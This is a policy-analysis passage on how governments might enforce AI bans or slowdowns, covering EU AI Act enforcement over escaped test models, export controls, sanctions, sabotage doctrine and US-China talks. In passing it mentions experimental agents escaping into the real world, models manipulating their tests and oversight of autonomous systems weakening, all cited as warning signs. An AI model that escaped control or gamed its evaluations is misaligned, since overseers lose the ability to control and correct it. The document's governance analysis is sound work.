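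Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December, based on unnamed sources, that the European Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The companies have a serious legal defence because the act may not cover escaped test models, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised. The act exempts research and testing, except for tests in real-world conditions, and neither company had set out to run such a test. The Commission told MLex that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument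 against the companies, that they had failed to assess risks properly during their internal research.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, said this was not enough for legal certainty. If the exemption does cover escaped models, he thinks the act needs changing, because the risk begins when the technology exists, even if customers can't buy it yet. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that nobody should read the act as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

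The exemption is reasonable in a law about products, since a laboratory must test a model to learn whether it is safe to sell. A development ban would need a much narrower one, such as permission to test for a banned ability on a sealed network.

The AI Office also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), too few to assign one to each company it deals with and also test the companies' models. Of the office's 140 staff, 40 worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A panel of 60 independent experts supports them. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

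A regulator can find it harder to get information from companies it has the power to punish. In July Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic preferred to have Britain's AI Security Institute evaluate their models because the institute had no regulatory power. The AI Office seems aware of the problem. WSGR Data Advisor reports that the office wants to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if these fail.

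### When the company or the model leaves

A company cannot avoid the EU's bans on selling AI by moving its headquarters, because the AI Act applies to anyone who supplies European customers. A ban on training is easier to avoid. The company could rent a data centre in a country without such a ban and sell the finished model from there, much as the start-up Preventive considered working on gene-edited babies in the United Arab Emirates. A government can make this harder by applying its rules to its citizens wherever they work. Since 2022, for example, Americans have needed a licence to help certain advanced chip factories in China. A similar rule for forbidden AI projects would deter only engineers who wanted to return home at some point.

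Once a model's weights are published, there may be no company left to punish. Regulators could order sites such as Hugging Face to remove a forbidden model and could forbid businesses to use it, which would keep it out of most commercial products. But people who already had a copy could go on sharing it. A legislature could make it a crime to possess the weights of a very dangerous model, as many countries do with images of child abuse. But a file of weights looks like any other large file, so the police would find most copies only by chance.

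A company can refuse connections from a country that has banned its model, but users can evade the block with software that disguises their location. Scannell doubts that restricting a model in Europe would matter if it stayed available online. He is probably too pessimistic about ordinary products, because most people and nearly all large businesses will not bother to evade a block. He is right about a model that helps to design pathogens, because the few people who would evade the block are the ones the ban is meant to stop.

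A ban can also affect people abroad whom it has no reason to target. After the US order in June, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, protested that Europe was "not a security risk", and the Commission warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (The Star, 2026).

### Why banks are easier to supervise

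Amodei's plan to put independent evaluators inside AI companies resembles bank supervision. In the United States, examiners work inside the largest banks throughout the year. They can see the books and demand changes, and in the worst case the authorities close a bank.

Bank supervision works partly because a bank depends on the state that supervises it. It needs a licence to take deposits and access to the country's payment system. An AI company needs neither, and can serve customers from abroad. Bank examiners also measure capital, loans and cash in money, under shared accounting rules, but AI has no such agreed measure. Leicht, in his discussion with Singer for the Carnegie Endowment, said that the industry had yet to decide whether a slowdown would limit the abilities of models, the use of compute, or the way companies divide their resources between serving customers and building new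 systems, and the two leave the question open.

Bank failures are also easier to repair. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, American regulators closed it on a Friday and gave depositors access to all their money on the Monday. Nobody could similarly undo the theft of a model's weights. The Federal Reserve later admitted that its examiners had found weaknesses at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough. AI evaluators could fail in the same way, and they would have less experience and much less time than bank examiners.

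Supervision could still help enforce a ban if evaluators had the power to stop a project before it failed. The supervised company would also need to have something to lose by disobeying. A government that controlled access to large numbers of AI chips could threaten to cut off a developer, and perhaps a foreign state as well.

### Chips and sanctions

The United States and its allies control most of the supply chain for advanced chips, so American export controls are the most obvious way to press China to accept a limit on AI. The controls slow Chinese developers without military force, although chip smuggling and rented data centres abroad weaken them. But export controls give a government leverage only if it is willing to lift them in return for something.

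The Trump administration has mostly exchanged access to chips for money. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of some AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, after first asking for 20 (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). In December it allowed sales of more powerful chips for 25 percent. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) criticised the first deal for muddling security and trade, and noted that a levy does not address Washington's security concerns. After the second deal, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that Trump did not seem to have received anything from China in return.

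China may also want the chips less than Washington assumes. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities would limit purchases of some approved chips and keep them out of subsidy programmes. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Beijing had signalled that it would make customers keep using Huawei products, with foreign chips filling the gaps. China planned to build a domestic supply chain before the American restrictions began, but every new restriction strengthens the case for doing so, which weakens the threat to withhold chips over time.

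Export controls also harm the country that imposes them. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* names four American chipmakers, including Intel and Qualcomm, that had earned more in China than in the United States. It also reports that China responded by restricting exports of rare earth minerals, of which it controls about 70 percent of the world's supply. A dispute over AI could therefore interrupt the production of cars and weapons.

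Sanctions go further, for example by freezing a country's assets or cutting its banks off from foreign ones. Their record against nuclear programmes is mixed. Iran accepted limits on its programme in 2015 after years of sanctions, then exceeded those limits after the United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in 2006 and five more by 2017, despite increasingly severe UN sanctions. Both economies were small and fairly isolated. China is the main trading partner of much of the world, so sanctions on the same scale would do great damage to the countries imposing them. Beijing knows this, so the threat is more believable against a small state that offers to host laboratories moving to avoid a ban elsewhere.

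### Threatening to slow a rival down

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose using this pressure to reach an agreement. They start from the view that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development to encourage a deal that slows both countries.

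Such a threat could work if Beijing would rather accept a mutual slowdown than race while the United States hinders it. Suppose Beijing values an unhindered race at 10, a mutual slowdown at 6, and a race in which the United States hinders China at 4. These numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Without the threat, Beijing prefers to race. If it believes the threat, it prefers the slowdown. But if the slowdown froze China in second place, it might be worth only 3 to Beijing, which would then refuse even under threat. The terms therefore have to leave China some chance of catching up.

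American supporters of a slowdown disagree with that condition. In his September essay, Amodei asked for cooperation with China but also for continued restrictions on advanced chips to preserve the United States' lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), described Beijing's doubt about what cooperation would consist of if Washington wants help with safety while restricting China's access to compute. In the example, China has nothing to gain by agreeing if it expects throttling whatever it does.

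The threat must also be believable, and the chip sales of 2025 make it less so. A government that has just sold access to its chips for a quarter of the revenue will struggle to convince anyone that it would end those sales and accept the retaliation. And as China makes more of its own chips, the value of the throttled race rises from 4 towards 6. The threat stops working once that value passes 6, so Goldstein and Salib's proposal becomes less useful each year that the United States delays it.

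### Threatening sabotage

A state might also threaten to wreck a rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. They called this stand-off "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would first spy on the training run and attack it covertly. If that failed, it could attack the data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre itself. Since each side would expect this, neither would try to win outright. The paper also proposed making these steps clear in advance and building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

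Sabotage is much cheaper than sanctions if it works, and a state can use it without anyone's agreement. It has also delayed a weapons programme without starting a war. The Stuxnet computer worm is thought to have destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. But Iran replaced them within months, and it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Critics at the RAND Corporation objected that threatening to strike first could make a crisis less stable. Everyone would recognise the nuclear attack that nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent, but a state would have to judge when a rival's training run had become too dangerous. The rival might see the strike only as an unprovoked attack on its economy. A government that expected an attack would have reasons to hide its data centres, guard them with its armed forces, or hurry to finish training before the strike.

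The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that the strategy also has an "observability problem", because the size of a data centre is a poor guide to how close a project is to superintelligence. A state could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. More efficient training makes this worse, since it lets developers use smaller sites. Sabotage also stops working once the weights exist in several places. Yudkowsky and Soares accept force as a last resort for a coalition enforcing a treaty that forbids the projects. Under such a treaty, a state would at least know beforehand which projects could bring an attack, and inspectors could settle some suspicions before anyone used force.

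### Restraint on conditions

A government can avoid both acting alone and forcing others to join by passing a ban that takes effect only when enough other countries have done the same. In the earlier example of costs and benefits, a ban was worth having only if less than 60 percent of the risk came from outside it. A legislature could pass the law now and have it take effect once the countries responsible for more than 40 percent of the risk had joined. Nobody can measure shares of risk, so the law would need a substitute measure, such as shares of the world's AI chips.

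If a treaty takes effect only after enough countries have joined, none of them has to fear being the only one to hold back, but they may all wait for others to join first. The treaty that bans all nuclear tests must be ratified by 44 named countries. It is still not in force 30 years after it opened for signature, because the United States, China and several others have not ratified it. Even so, North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025, so a treaty can support restraint even when it is not in force. A lower threshold for taking effect would be safer for an AI treaty, as long as the required countries included those whose absence would defeat its purpose.

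Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, would attach the condition to events instead. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two governments should not try to negotiate how fast AI may develop. They should agree in advance on warning signs, and on particular steps in development that both would slow or pause when the signs appeared. Her examples include:

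- a rapid rise in how much AI research AI does by itself
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in the use of compute
- practices that leave people less able to see what autonomous systems are doing.

The pause would begin before a model had the dangerous ability, while there was still time to act. Wagman reasons that neither government gains from losing control of such a system, even though they disagree about surveillance, censorship and war. The Center for American Progress, writing before the September talks, also thought that a slowdown required mutual self-interest rather than trust.

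Such a pact would be fairly easy to sign because neither side would have to give anything up at first, but difficulties would come later. A foreign government might notice a large rise in the use of compute, but most of the other warning signs would appear only in a company's internal records. The country where a sign appeared would probably be the one in the lead, so it would have the most to lose from pausing and the best opportunity to keep quiet. The two sides would also have to agree on numerical thresholds. "A rapid rise" in automated research could already describe 2026, and each government would be tempted to say that the rise had happened only in the other country.

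Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that compliance becomes the sensible choice. She used to lead the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets rules against money laundering, and its methods suggest one way to penalise cheating. It has no police or treaty behind it. Its members review one another and publish a list of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. Chip suppliers and cloud companies could do something similar to a country that harboured forbidden AI projects. This would be much less effective against the United States or China, which are too important for others to shun.

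### What Washington and Beijing have said

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. A 2026 opinion column in Townhall claims that the talks produced nothing because the United States had no leverage. It recommends that the two presidents settle for one joint sentence acknowledging a shared risk, and that each name an official to build on it. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi did agree that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put this in writing.

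The exchanges in autumn 2026 covered more ambitious subjects but were less firm. The table separates public records from statements that depend on one side's account.

| 2026 | What was at issue | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Trump played down calls to slow AI and said that "whoever wins AI, wins" | Public remark |
| 14 September | China's foreign ministry answered Amodei's call for a slowdown by condemning "fearmongering" | Press conference |
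| September, after a summit | An AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents | American announcement |
| November, at Shenzhen | The need for some "joint guardrails" | Trump's remark, without details |
| November, at Shenzhen | Keeping AI "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
| November, at Shenzhen | Human involvement in all military decisions made with AI | Remark by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
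| November | The danger of losing control of AI | Essay in a Communist Party journal |

Beijing's rejection in September was a reply to Amodei, who had called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, also said that all parties should work together on AI. The state-run Global Times was harsher and called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for the AI sector, according to ABC News. Beijing objected to the chip controls at least as much as to the slowdown. Around the same time, the head of China's Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks.

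The presidents were due to meet less than two weeks later. Axios reported that the United States then announced the dialogue and the incident channel. Such a channel could keep one government from mistaking the other's runaway AI agents for a deliberate attack, which is a realistic worry after the summer's escapes, but it does not oblige either side to stop anything.

The agreements from Shenzhen are harder to assess. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), relates Trump's remark about guardrails and the Chinese account. Voice of America reported that Bessent's version, which included an agreement on military decisions, appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Even if both leaders meant it, requiring a person to be "involved" would permit almost everything their armies now do, since a commander who switches on an autonomous weapon meets that requirement.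 None of these exchanges is known to limit what either country may build.

The Chinese essay may matter more than the summit language. It appeared in November in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, and warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The Party uses the journal to tell its officials what to take seriously, and the essay fits Singer's view that Beijing's position could change, although it is not a policy and Beijing may partly want to look responsible abroad. If the dialogue continues, a list of warning signs like Wagman's would be a natural topic, because each government could accept it without admitting that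 it was behind.
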